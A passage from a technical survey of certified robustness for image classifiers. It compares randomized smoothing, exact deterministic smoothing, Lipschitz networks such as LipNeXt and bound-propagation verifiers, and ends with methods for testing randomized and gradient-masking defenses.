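Suppose a network assigns the label "cat" everywhere except in tiny regions around 100,000 points, each formed by adding one of the fixed noise draws to the altered image x + δ. Gaussian noise almost never lands in these regions, so the exact average is "cat" for every image, and a vote with fresh noise would give the same label. But with the fixed draws, every noisy copy of x + δ lands in one of the regions, and the vote is unanimous for the wrong label. If the program uses the same draws to compute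 a certificate for x + δ, it certifies the wrong label at a radius of 3.8σ.

No real network would have holes in exactly these places by accident, but the theorem assumes nothing about the network, so it cannot exclude a milder version of the same problem. Lucas and colleagues found that fixed and fresh noise gave similar accuracy under PGD, but an attack's failure does not prove robustness. Ahmadi and colleagues' bound does provide a proof for seeds drawn in advance, but it required an impractical number of draws for CIFAR-10. The developer can also keep the original guarantee by drawing new noise for each query, which requires no permanent secret.

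### Noise that a program can average exactly

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) treats smoothing as a general method that is not limited to Gaussian noise. Any noise works if nearby inputs produce similar distributions of noisy copies and one can calculate how much the output probabilities may differ. If the noise takes only a few values, a program can run the network on every noisy copy of the input and needs no confidence bound.

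A separate noise value for each pixel makes the number of combinations enormous. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) avoids this with a kind of noise that can depend on a single random number. Its method, Deterministic Smoothing with Splitting Noise (DSSN), cuts the range of possible values in two and replaces each pixel value with the middle of the part that contains it, rather than adding noise to the value.

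Let pixel values run from 0 to 1, and choose a noise level λ of at least 1/2. For each pixel i, draw a cutting point sᵢ that is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2λ. With a cut at 0.5, a value of 0.3 becomes 0.25 and a value of 0.6 becomes 0.75. A cut above 1 misses the range, and the pixel becomes 0.5 whatever its value was. (For smaller λ, the method makes several cuts.)

The guarantee takes three steps.

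1. If the attacker changes pixel i by δᵢ, its noisy value changes only if the cut falls between the old value and the new one. The probability of this is |δᵢ| / 2λ.
2. The probability that at least one noisy pixel changes is no more than the sum of these probabilities, which is ‖δ‖₁ / 2λ, where ‖δ‖₁ is the L1 size of the perturbation.
3. If no noisy pixel changes, the network receives exactly the same input and gives the same answer. The probability of any label can therefore change by at most ‖δ‖₁ / 2λ.

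The attacker can at worst lower the leading label by this amount and raise the runner-up by the same amount. The prediction therefore cannot change within an L1 distance of

R = λ · ( p₁ − p₂ )

The sum in step 2 is an upper limit whether or not the cuts are independent, so all of them can depend on one random number. Levine and Feizi choose a list of offsets vᵢ once, before training, and store the seed that generates it. They then set

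sᵢ = (s + vᵢ) mod 2λ

where s is the only quantity that still varies. Each cut remains uniformly distributed, as step 1 requires.

Image files store each colour value as one of 256 levels, 1/255 apart. Any two cuts between the same neighbouring levels split the values in the same way, so one cut halfway between each neighbouring pair is enough. This leaves 2λ × 255 values of s, and the program runs the network once for each to obtain the exact probabilities. With independent cuts, a CIFAR-10 image would need (2λ × 255)^3072 runs.

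A small example has two pixels, five levels (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) and λ = 0.5. There are four values of s, and the offsets are 0 and 0.5. The original image is (0.25, 0.75), and the attacker changes the first pixel to 0.5.

| s | Cuts | Original after noise | Altered image after noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/8 | 1/8 and 5/8 | 0.56, 0.81 | 0.56, 0.81 |
| 3/8 | 3/8 and 7/8 | 0.19, 0.44 | 0.69, 0.44 |
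| 5/8 | 5/8 and 1/8 | 0.31, 0.56 | 0.31, 0.56 |
| 7/8 | 7/8 and 3/8 | 0.44, 0.69 | 0.44, 0.69 |

Only one of the four noisy images differs, which matches the limit of 0.25 / (2 × 0.5) = 1/4. If the network labelled all four copies of the original as "cat", it will also label at least three copies of the altered image as "cat".

The seed for the offsets is fixed, and the certificate holds even if the attacker knows it, because the proof works for any list of offsets and the program averages over every value of s. With Gaussian smoothing, fixing the seed means averaging over only a small part of the noise. Levine and Feizi repeated their experiments with two more seeds, and the best certified accuracies differed by at most 0.65 percentage points.

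Ordinary added noise does not allow the same shortcut. Suppose a program adds the same random number, between −0.5 and 0.5, to both pixels of a two-pixel image, and a network labels the image "cat" when the first pixel exceeds the second by more than 0.4. The noise never changes the difference between the pixels, so the image (0.8, 0.2) is always labelled "cat" and (0.6, 0.4) never is. The probability of "cat" falls from 1 to 0 over an L1 distance of 0.4, although independent noise of this size would let it fall by at most 0.4.

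### Accuracy and speed of the exact method

Levine and Feizi compared DSSN with the best earlier method for the L1 norm, by Yang and colleagues, which adds independent uniform noise and samples 100,000 noisy copies. The figures are certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, each using the noise level and training method that did best at that radius.

| L1 radius | Sampled uniform noise | DSSN |
| --- | --- | --- |
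| 0.5 | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| 1.0 | 60.4% | 63.1% |
| 2.0 | 47.1% | 51.3% |
| 3.0 | 38.6% | 42.7% |
| 4.0 | 27.1% | 36.5% |

At the highest noise level, DSSN needs about 3,100 network runs per image. Certification took 0.41 seconds, compared with 13.44 seconds for the sampled method. DSSN also did better on ImageNet at all three noise levels tested.

Only part of the gain in accuracy comes from computing the average exactly. Levine and Feizi also tested splitting noise with independent cuts and sampling. At medium noise levels, this version did about as well as uniform noise and DSSN beat both, so the gain there came from removing the sampling error. At high noise levels, the sampled version already did much better than uniform noise. Uniform noise turns many pixels into values that carry no information about the original, and the network has to learn to ignore a wide range of these values, whereas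 with splitting noise it only has to ignore 0.5. At the lowest noise level, the methods hardly differed.

Exact probabilities also allow certificates that the usual sampling procedure cannot give. If the leading label has a probability of 0.45 and the runner-up 0.30, the sampling procedure returns no answer because no label's probability exceeds 1/2, but DSSN certifies an L1 radius of 0.15λ, or about 0.9 at the highest noise level.

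The guarantee is narrow, however. An L1 radius of 4 covers an attacker who moves four colour values from one extreme to the other, or 1,020 values by one level each. The usual L-infinity budget on CIFAR-10 allows a total L1 change of about 96. An L1 radius of 4 also guarantees an L2 radius of only 0.07, because an attacker can spread a small L2 change over all 3,072 values in the image. DSSN is the better choice against a few large changes, but it does not replace Gaussian smoothing in the L2 norm.

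### Exact smoothing against patches

In a patch attack, the attacker can change the pixels in a small area of the image by any amount, for example with a sticker, but can't change any pixels outside it. Levine and Feizi had already published an exact smoothing method against patch attacks in 2020. It classifies many partial views of the image, arranged so that a patch can affect only a limited share of them.

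Suppose the program classifies a CIFAR-10 image 32 times, each time using only a different vertical band four pixels wide, with the bands wrapping around at the edge. A patch five pixels wide can touch at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 bands, wherever the attacker puts it. Switching one vote from the leading label to the runner-up reduces the lead by two, so the patch can reduce it by at most 16. If "cat" gets 22 votes and no other label gets more than five, no such patch can change the result.

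The random version of this method would sample bands and estimate each label's share of the votes. Since there are only 32 positions, the program can try them all and compute the certificate by counting the votes. Narrow bands show the network little of the image, but wide bands expose more votes to the patch, so the developer has to choose the width carefully.

### Why Gaussian noise is harder

Gaussian noise can take infinitely many values, and rounding it to a few levels would still leave too many combinations to list. Even two possible noise values for each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values would give 2³⁰⁷² combinations. Making the noise depend on a single number would shorten the list, but the L2 proof needs noise in every direction. If all the noisy copies lie on one line, an attacker can shift the image sideways onto a parallel line that the original noise never reached, where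 the network can give a different label.

A program can compute the Gaussian average exactly for some simple base classifiers. For a two-class linear classifier, smoothing changes no labels, and the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary, which the developer could have computed without noise. Levine and Feizi describe an exact L2 method by Kao and colleagues (2020) for neural networks, whose computing time grows exponentially with the number of input values. To make the method usable, Kao and colleagues smooth only a small internal layer and limit the sensitivity of the layers before it by other means. They did not expect it to scale to ImageNet. In 2021, Levine and Feizi left open whether their own approach could extend to other norms.

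### Cheaper certificates with a weaker guarantee

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reduces the computation needed for Gaussian smoothing by giving up the guarantee for each image. Its method, ProxC, uses a small set of images to learn when a single noisy copy is enough to approve a prediction.

The developer collects a few hundred unlabelled images of the kind the system will receive and runs the ordinary smoothing certificate on each, at a chosen radius. The developer then runs the network on one noisy copy of each image and records its confidence. The threshold is set high enough that the network's confidence rarely exceeds it on images that the ordinary certificate rejected. After deployment, the program approves a prediction if the network's confidence on one noisy copy of the input is above the threshold.

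The guarantee is that, on average over future images, at most 5% are both approved and changed to a different label by the attacker. It holds even if the attacker perturbs every image within the radius r. An attacker can raise the probability of approval under Gaussian noise only by a limited amount, for the same reason that limits changes to the label. The developer allows for this by aiming for a lower rate on the unaltered images:

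Φ( Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ )

With σ = 0.5, this is 2.7% for a radius of 0.14, 0.4% for a radius of 0.5 and 0.08% for a radius of 0.75. The calculation also adds one false approval to those observed as a safety margin, so a target of 0.08% needs about 1,200 images even if no false approvals are observed. Zargarbashi and colleagues used 200 to 500, which probably explains why they report no result for this version at a radius of 0.75.

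The table compares ProxC with ordinary smoothing on ImageNet, using a ResNet-50 and σ = 0.5. Certified accuracy counts only predictions that are both certified and correct.

| L2 radius | Smoothing, images certified | ProxC, images approved | Smoothing, certified accuracy | ProxC, certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 56.1% | 48.5% |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% | 53.6% | 41.7% |
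| 0.50 | 54.7% | 29.0% | 47.6% | 28.0% |

Ordinary smoothing used 2,000 network runs per image here, and ProxC used 51. Fifty of those 51 runs choose the label by a vote, so the often-quoted 1,950-fold reduction applies only to the certification step. The program can also run the full certificate whenever ProxC rejects an image. At a radius of 0.14, this combination approved 72.4% of the images with an average of 829 runs per image, while smoothing alone used about 2.4 times as many.

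More computation before deployment makes larger radii possible. ProxC approved 38.9% of images at a radius of 0.75 when it used 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image and a larger system that removes the noise with a diffusion model before classifying. Ordinary smoothing certified 59.8% at that radius with the same system.

For security, this relaxation matters much more than the failure probability of ordinary smoothing. The 5% limit applies only to the average over a fixed population of images, so an attacker who can choose which photographs to submit can look for the kinds on which ProxC makes mistakes. Approval also depends on a fresh noise draw, so an attacker can resubmit a misclassified altered image until ProxC approves it. Zargarbashi and colleagues propose the method for uses that can tolerate some false approvals, such as auditing large datasets, monitoring, and deciding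 when to run the compute-intensive certificate.

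## Certificates for networks that use no noise

If a network uses no noise, a certificate can cover the function the network computes rather than an average that must be estimated. This requires a bound on how much the function can change near an input. A Lipschitz network builds this bound into its layers. Bound propagation calculates one for each input, and exact verification splits the region of permitted inputs into cases until it has settled every one.

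### A limit on sensitivity

A function is L-Lipschitz if moving its input by some distance moves its output by at most L times that distance. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on Lipschitz networks, explains how to compute a certificate from a single run of the network when L is known.

Suppose the network gives each label a score and returns the label with the highest. If an attacker moves the image by δ, measured in the L2 norm, the list of scores moves by at most L‖δ‖. The winner's lead over a rival shrinks fastest when the winner's score falls and the rival's rises by the same amount. If each changes by a, the lead falls by 2a while the list of scores moves by √2 · a. The lead therefore falls by at most √2 · L‖δ‖, and the prediction cannot change within an L2 distance of

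R = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

For example, let L = 1 and let the scores be 0.9 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and −0.1 for "fox". The lead is 0.6, so the radius is 0.6 / 1.414, or about 0.424. In the worst case, a perturbation of that size lowers "cat" and raises "dog" until both score 0.6. With L = 10, the same scores would give a certified radius of only 0.042.

Almost every ordinary network has a Lipschitz constant, though the standard attention layers at the core of transformers do not. A matrix's constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and multiplying the constants of all the layers gives an upper limit for the network. That limit is usually far too high, because different layers stretch different directions. If one matrix doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse, together they leave every vector unchanged.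 The true constant is 1 but the product is 4, which makes the certified radius four times too small, and such errors multiply over dozens of layers.

Orthogonal matrices avoid this loss because they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Early methods added a penalty to the training loss that pushed each matrix towards orthogonality, but the matrices were only approximately orthogonal. Later methods guarantee orthogonality by computing each matrix from free parameters. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal for any square matrix θ. In two dimensions it is a rotation, and training adjusts the angle.

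Certifying a large radius requires both a small Lipschitz constant L and a large lead for the correct label. To certify a radius of 1 with L = 1, the correct label has to lead by more than 1.41, so developers train with losses that penalise any smaller lead. Without a small constant, a small perturbation can erase even a large lead. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-56 gives an image a lead of 10.2, but the lead vanishes about 0.07 away. A 1-Lipschitz network certifies the same image to a radius of 0.24.

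### LipNeXt

For years, Lipschitz networks stayed small and did badly on ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them to two billion parameters. Each block multiplies the channels at every position by an orthogonal matrix, shifts a quarter of the channels by one position up, down, left or right, and reverses the first multiplication. It then applies a second orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of three-quarters of the channels. None of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs.

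The shifts replace convolutions, which normally combine neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with wrap-around edges, preserves all distances only if its filter has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter shifts the image and, if the entry is −1, flips its sign. Without the shifts, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

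The other change is in training, where LipNeXt stores the orthogonal matrices themselves and updates each by multiplying it by a small rotation. Because the rotations are small, the first few terms of a series approximate them well and take only a few matrix multiplications to compute. Once per epoch, LipNeXt replaces each matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one.

The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10. BRO is an earlier type of orthogonal layer, and AOL keeps its matrices nearly orthogonal. The generated images come from a diffusion model and serve as extra training data.

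| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | L2 radius 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AOL | 136 million | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRO | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRO | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
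| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Generated images improved certified accuracy more than network size did. They raised BRO's certified accuracy at the largest radius by 12 points, and LipNeXt, with more than seven times as many parameters, scored only 1.3 points above that. Without generated images, the larger LipNeXt did worse than the smaller one at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

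On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter model certified 41.2% of the images correctly at a radius of 36/255. A separate version trained for a radius of 1 certified 22.4%. The paper reports gains of 3 and 8 points over earlier Lipschitz networks, but those networks had far fewer parameters; the one compared at radius 1 had 51 million. At 36/255, a BRO network with 86 million parameters, trained with generated images, had already reached 40.7%.

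Wider layers still helped. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0% as the layers became four times as wide. Increasing the depth beyond 64 layers gave no further improvement.

### Proofs about real numbers, programs with rounding

The Lipschitz certificate assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. LipNeXt trains in a 16-bit number format, and its matrices drift slightly between corrections. If each of the 96 matrix multiplications in a 32-block network stretched some vector by 0.1%, the network's Lipschitz constant could be as high as 1.10, and the program would overstate every radius by up to 10%. Correcting the matrices a final time in higher precision and measuring an upper limit on each one's constant would remove most of this risk.

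Bad estimates of the constant do more harm. A deterministic certificate has no failure probability to report, but it can still be false if the program's value of L is too small. Many programs estimate how far a matrix can stretch a vector by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of the well-known certifier GloRo that found exploitable faults of this general kind. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of test digits at a radius of 1.58, but adversarial examples turned up within that distance far more often than the certificates allowed.

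### An interval through two neurons

Bound propagation works on networks without a special architecture. It starts from the range of values the attacker can give each pixel and computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer. The method suits the L-infinity norm, where the permitted region is exactly a range for each pixel.

Take a network with one input x, which is 0 before the attack and which the attacker can set anywhere from −1 to 1. Its two hidden neurons use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero:

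h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x + 0.5)

Let the correct label's lead be

m = 0.6 + h₁ − h₂

At x = 0, the lead m is 0.1, so the prediction is right. Certifying it requires showing that m stays above zero.

1. x lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1.
2. x + 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1.5.
3. The lowest lead these ranges allow is 0.6 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.9.

The certificate fails even though the attacker can't change the label. The lead is exactly 0.1 for any x above 0 and at least 0.1 for any x below 0. The value −0.9 would need h₁ = 0, which requires x to be 0 or less, and h₂ = 1.5, which requires x = 1. Intervals don't account for both neurons depending on the same input, and each further layer can add to the error.

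Linear relaxation keeps that dependence by bounding each neuron with straight lines in x instead of fixed numbers. Over the permitted range, the line from the lowest to the highest point of h₂ lies above it, so h₂ ≤ 0.75(x + 1). Any line αx with α between 0 and 1 lies below h₁. Choosing α = 0.75 makes the x terms cancel:

m ≥ 0.6 + 0.75x − 0.75(x + 1) = −0.15

This bound is much closer to the true minimum of 0.1, but still negative. The remaining error comes from replacing a bent function with straight lines. The bound also depends on the slope α. It would be −0.40 with α = 1 and −0.90 with α = 0, which is no better than the interval bound. Modern verifiers therefore use gradient steps to choose the slopes for thousands of neurons at once.

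### Splitting the problem into cases

A ReLU neuron is hard to bound only if its input can be either positive or negative. Exact verifiers split the problem at such neurons and bound each case separately. In the example, splitting at x = 0 is enough.

- If x ≥ 0, both neurons are active, so h₁ = x and h₂ = x + 0.5. The lead is exactly 0.1.
- If x < 0, then h₁ = 0. The input to h₂ now lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the upper line becomes 0.5(x + 1), which is below 0.5. The lead is therefore above 0.1.

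Both cases are safe, which proves the prediction robust. With enough time, this method, known as branch and bound, either proves robustness or finds an adversarial example. But n undecided neurons can require up to 2ⁿ cases, which is about a billion for 30 neurons. The problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so an algorithm that is fast on all of them is unlikely to exist. In practice, good bounds settle most cases early, and the time needed varies enormously between images.

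The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, uses gradient steps to choose the slopes, includes the conditions from each split in its bounds, and processes many cases at once on a graphics card. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that it took first place in the July 2026 competition, ahead of Vibecheck and PyRAT. Eleven teams took part, up from eight in the 2025 competition, which is described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). A tool earns 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for each wrong answer.

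The test problems show roughly what size of network the tools can handle. One set uses CIFAR-100 networks close to a standard ResNet-18, with a limit of 100 seconds per image. Another uses vision transformers with only two or three layers and about 60% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, tested at an L-infinity budget of 1/255. The largest network has 138 million parameters, though in some of its problems the attacker can change only one pixel. The designers often remove images that are too easy, so the share of problems a tool solves is a poor guide to its performance on ordinary images.

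Verifiers can also have bugs, so one set of problems contains hidden adversarial examples that PGD has trouble finding, to catch tools that claim false proofs. Rounding causes disputes even without a bug, because two programs can compute slightly different outputs from the same network. In 2026 the organisers stopped accepting counterexamples that lie slightly outside the permitted region. They still award points if the output misses the required value by at most 0.0001, but such a result can no longer overturn another tool's proof.

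### Training networks that are easier to verify

For an ordinary network, bounds quickly become too wide to prove anything. Certified training therefore includes the bounds in the loss, so that the network learns weights that keep them tight. Cullen and colleagues list this change to training as a drawback of bound propagation, along with time and memory use that grow with the network's size.

Ladner and colleagues report recent results for L-infinity budgets on small, seven-layer networks. α,β-CROWN could run for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 images.

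| Images and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

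At a perturbation size of 2/255, it is unknown which CIFAR-10 network is more robust, because the wide network's true robust accuracy lies between 60.3% and 74.6% and the standard network's lies between 66.0% and 72.6%. Verification took about 17 days of computing time on the wide network's undecided images alone. A better verifier could raise the wide network's certified accuracy without any change to the network.

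Two other papers train the certified network to imitate an adversarially trained one. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses the same kind of seven-layer network. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports gains similar to those of the best recent methods, with some extra computation. It leaves out CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where it calls Lipschitz-based methods the "unquestioned state-of-the-art". Unlike LipNeXt, the Lipschitz networks it refers to are built for the L-infinity norm.

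At this budget, Brau and colleagues put the best measured accuracy of an uncertified defence on CIFAR-10 at 74%, for a network adversarially trained on 300 million generated images. This is about twice the certified accuracy in the table, though it is only an upper limit on the network's true robust accuracy.

### The same images, norm and radius

LipNeXt and the original smoothing experiments by Cohen and colleagues both report results on ImageNet for the L2 norm, which allows a direct comparison.

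| L2 radius | Certificate | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Extra training data | Network runs to certify one image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 36/255 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% | none | 1 |
| 36/255 | Smoothing, σ = 0.25 | 67% | at least 49% | none | about 100,000 |
| 1.0 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% | none | 1 |
| 1.0 | Smoothing, σ = 0.50 | 57% | 37% | none | about 100,000 |

The entry "at least 49%" is a lower bound because it is smoothing's certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, and every certificate at 0.5 also covers 36/255 (about 0.14). The number of runs overstates the difference in computation, because each run of LipNeXt uses a much larger network. Hu and colleagues point out that most smoothing results rest on at most 1,000 test images. Even with 500, the standard error would be about two percentage points, too small to explain a gap of nearly 15.

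On these figures, deterministic proofs come with lower accuracy on ImageNet. A Lipschitz network from 2026 certifies fewer images than the 2019 smoothing method, which others have since improved. But the Lipschitz network's certificate is immediate and has no sampling error.

Networks that use no noise lose accuracy on ImageNet because a program must be able to bound their sensitivity in a single run, not because they are deterministic. The exact average that smoothing estimates by sampling is also deterministic, and it has the accuracy in the table apart from sampling error. In the L1 norm, Levine and Feizi's exact certificates even beat the sampled ones.

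### What the restricted architecture costs

At radius 1, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is about 15 points below smoothing's, and roughly ten of those points come from its lower clean accuracy. Smoothing certifies 65% of the images it classifies correctly (37 out of 57). If LipNeXt certified the same share, its certified accuracy would be 26.6% instead of 22.4%, still more than ten points behind. The other four points or so come from smaller certificates. This split is only approximate, because training can trade clean accuracy for larger certificates, or the reverse.

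Smoothing also imposes a Lipschitz limit. If p is the probability of a label under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, then Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of L2 distance, for any base network. The radius that Cohen and colleagues proved follows from this limit, just as the Lipschitz radius follows from the score margin. But smoothing limits only the final average, whereas a Lipschitz network needs a limit in every layer.

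In theory, the limit on every layer need not matter. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that 1-Lipschitz residual networks can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region. That would be enough for two classes, but the case of several outputs remains open. The proof does not establish how large the network must be or whether training will find the right weights. LipNeXt improves steadily with width, which suggests that size is part of the problem.

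### How loose the bounds are

Looseness can be measured separately by applying the Lipschitz and smoothing certificates to the same network. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) does this for a Lipschitz network that labels every pixel of a photograph. Smoothing needed more than 1,000 noisy copies to beat the Lipschitz certificate, and at that point it took about 2,000 times as long per image. The Lipschitz bound was therefore fairly, but not perfectly, tight on this network. The network had been built to make that bound tight, and on an ordinary network the Lipschitz certificate would be almost useless.

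Bound propagation loses more to loose bounds. The undecided images in the certified-training table are those that even an exact verifier could not settle in the time allowed. Training for tight bounds reduces their number but also lowers clean accuracy, which is only 57% for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Loose bounds therefore indirectly cause part of the accuracy loss that seems to come from the architecture or the training.

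### L-infinity attacks in high dimension

Smoothing does badly against L-infinity attacks on large images, so poor deterministic results there do not show that removing noise is to blame. An attacker who changes each of d pixel values by ε moves the image an L2 distance of ε√d. If 99% of the noisy copies get the same label, Gaussian smoothing needs a standard deviation of at least

σ = ε√d / 2.33

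to cover such a change. For ε = 8/255, this is 0.75 on a CIFAR-10 image and 5.2 on an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, where pixel values run only from 0 to 1. Noise five times as large as the whole range leaves almost nothing of the picture.

Changing the shape of the noise does not solve the problem. Suppose the attacker adds ε to some pixels and subtracts it from the others. Suppose also that the base network's label depends only on the average of the pixel values, each multiplied by the sign of the attack at that pixel. The attack moves this average by ε. Noise that is independent between pixels, with standard deviation σ on each, moves it by only about σ/√d, because most of the noise cancels. The network can then easily detect the attack despite the noise and output a different label.

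Correlating the noise between pixels can stop it cancelling along some patterns, but not all. The variance of the noise along a pattern averages exactly σ²/d over all possible patterns, so at least one pattern has no more than that. A standard inequality then shows that any added noise needs a standard deviation of at least about ε√d / 11 if the certificate uses only a 99% vote. For ImageNet at 8/255, that is 1.1, which is still more than the full range of pixel values.

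This argument assumes the worst possible base network, so it may not apply to certificates that use more information about the network. Bound propagation and L-infinity Lipschitz networks use such information and are the better choice for the L-infinity norm. An L2 Lipschitz certificate loses the same factor of √d as smoothing. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt's largest reported L2 radius, 108/255, covers every L-infinity change up to about 1.95/255. Its certified accuracy at that radius is 55.8%, compared with 66.0% for certified training at an L-infinity radius of 2/255, even though LipNeXt was trained with generated images.

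### Combining Lipschitz layers with noise

The worst-case network in the smoothing proof changes its label abruptly, but a Lipschitz network's scores cannot change abruptly. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses this fact to compute a larger certified radius for a Lipschitz network under noise. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy came closer to the accuracy under PGD than the standard certificate's did. The method still needs sampling, so it is not deterministic.

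HyCAS adds noise inside the network as well as to the image. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) builds it from 1-Lipschitz layers with random filters and random attention noise, and reports higher certified accuracy than several Lipschitz and smoothing methods. The certificate relies on the claim that the whole network is at most 2-Lipschitz, which would give a radius of a quarter of the gap between the top two average scores.

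The claim does not follow from the argument given. Each block adds a 1-Lipschitz function of its input to the input itself, so a single block can have a Lipschitz constant of 2. The bounds multiply when blocks follow one another, so the same reasoning gives a bound of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 for ten blocks, and the guaranteed radius would be 512 times smaller. The actual constant may be far lower, but proving that would take a different argument. The certificate also uses scores averaged over the internal noise, and a program would normally have to estimate those averages by sampling.

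Some of the reported accuracies are also questionable. Dhar and colleagues report 8.5% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 2.0 with σ = 0.25. At this noise level, the usual smoothing procedure with 100,000 votes cannot certify a radius above about 0.95, and certifying a radius of 2.0 would take about 10¹⁶ unanimous votes. The 8.5% figure is not evidence that the hybrid outperforms either of its parts unless a different, valid certificate supports it.

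## How determinism helps testers and attackers

A deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input, so a tester can compare two attacks on each input without repeating any query. Attackers benefit from this consistency too. Testers and attackers also both rely on the program matching its mathematical description, and rounding alone can make the two differ.

### Fixing the randomness first

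Carlini and colleagues recommend testing a randomised defence in stages.

1. Choose one random draw and use it for every prediction.
2. Attack this fixed version. If the attack fails, it is probably faulty, so repair it.
3. Once the attack succeeds, restore the randomness slowly and check that the success rate begins to fall.

Holding the random draw fixed rules out noisy gradients as the reason an attack fails, so the tester can look for other causes, such as a bug or stopping too early.

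A tester can restore the randomness gradually by letting the defence choose from a growing list of known draws, as in the experiment suggested for diffusion purification. While the list is short, the tester can compare an exact attack, which averages the gradient over every draw on the list, with an attack that samples only a few. If the exact attack leaves 30% accuracy with 16 draws and the sampling attack leaves 55%, at least 25 points of the apparent robustness come from noisy gradients.

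The advice in step 2 suits a defence whose robustness supposedly comes from randomness. A defence that also includes adversarial training should partly resist an attack on a fixed draw, so a failed attack is harder to interpret. For example, the energy-based defence resisted PGD almost equally well with fixed and fresh noise, which could mean that its cleaning works or that PGD fails against both versions. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying the attack on a deliberately weak model to check whether it works at all. A gradient-free search is a more direct test.

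### Searching a few directions completely

Testers cannot search every permitted image. Nine settings for each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values would give 9³⁰⁷² images, a number with 2,932 digits. Lucas and colleagues' method, Subspace Grid-sweep, therefore searches only a small subspace, made up of the images a tester can reach by combining a few fixed directions of change.

1. Choose between one and six directions at right angles to each other, each a pattern of changes to all the pixels.
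2. Place evenly spaced values along each direction and classify every combination that lies within the perturbation budget.
3. Classify the same number of random points from the same region, because a grid can miss adversarial examples between its points or near the edge of the budget.
4. Run PGD in the same subspace from 1, 10 and 20 starting points.
5. Compare the images for which each method found an adversarial example.

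To keep PGD in the subspace, write the perturbed image as

x′ = x + Mᵀz

where the rows of M are the K chosen directions and z holds K numbers, one for each direction. The gradient with respect to z is M times the gradient with respect to the pixels, so PGD adjusts K numbers instead of 3,072.

With B values in each of K directions, the grid has Bᴷ points. Nine values in six directions give 531,441 points if the budget limits each direction separately, as in the L-infinity norm. An L2 budget excludes the corners of the grid, leaving 23,793 points if the nine values are evenly spaced from one end of the budget to the other. Testing the full grid on a randomised model, with 100 draws per point, would take 53 million network runs.

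### The k-Winners-Take-All test

Lucas and colleagues tried the method on k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defence designed to make gradients useless. After each layer, the network keeps the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. Suppose two neurons output 3.0 and 2.9, k is 1, and the next layer adds the first output to the score for "cat" and the second to the score for "dog". The scores are 3.0 and 0. If the attacker raises the second neuron's output by 0.2, the scores become 0 and 3.1. But until the second output exceeds the first, its gradient is zero, so the gradient doesn't guide PGD toward raising that output.

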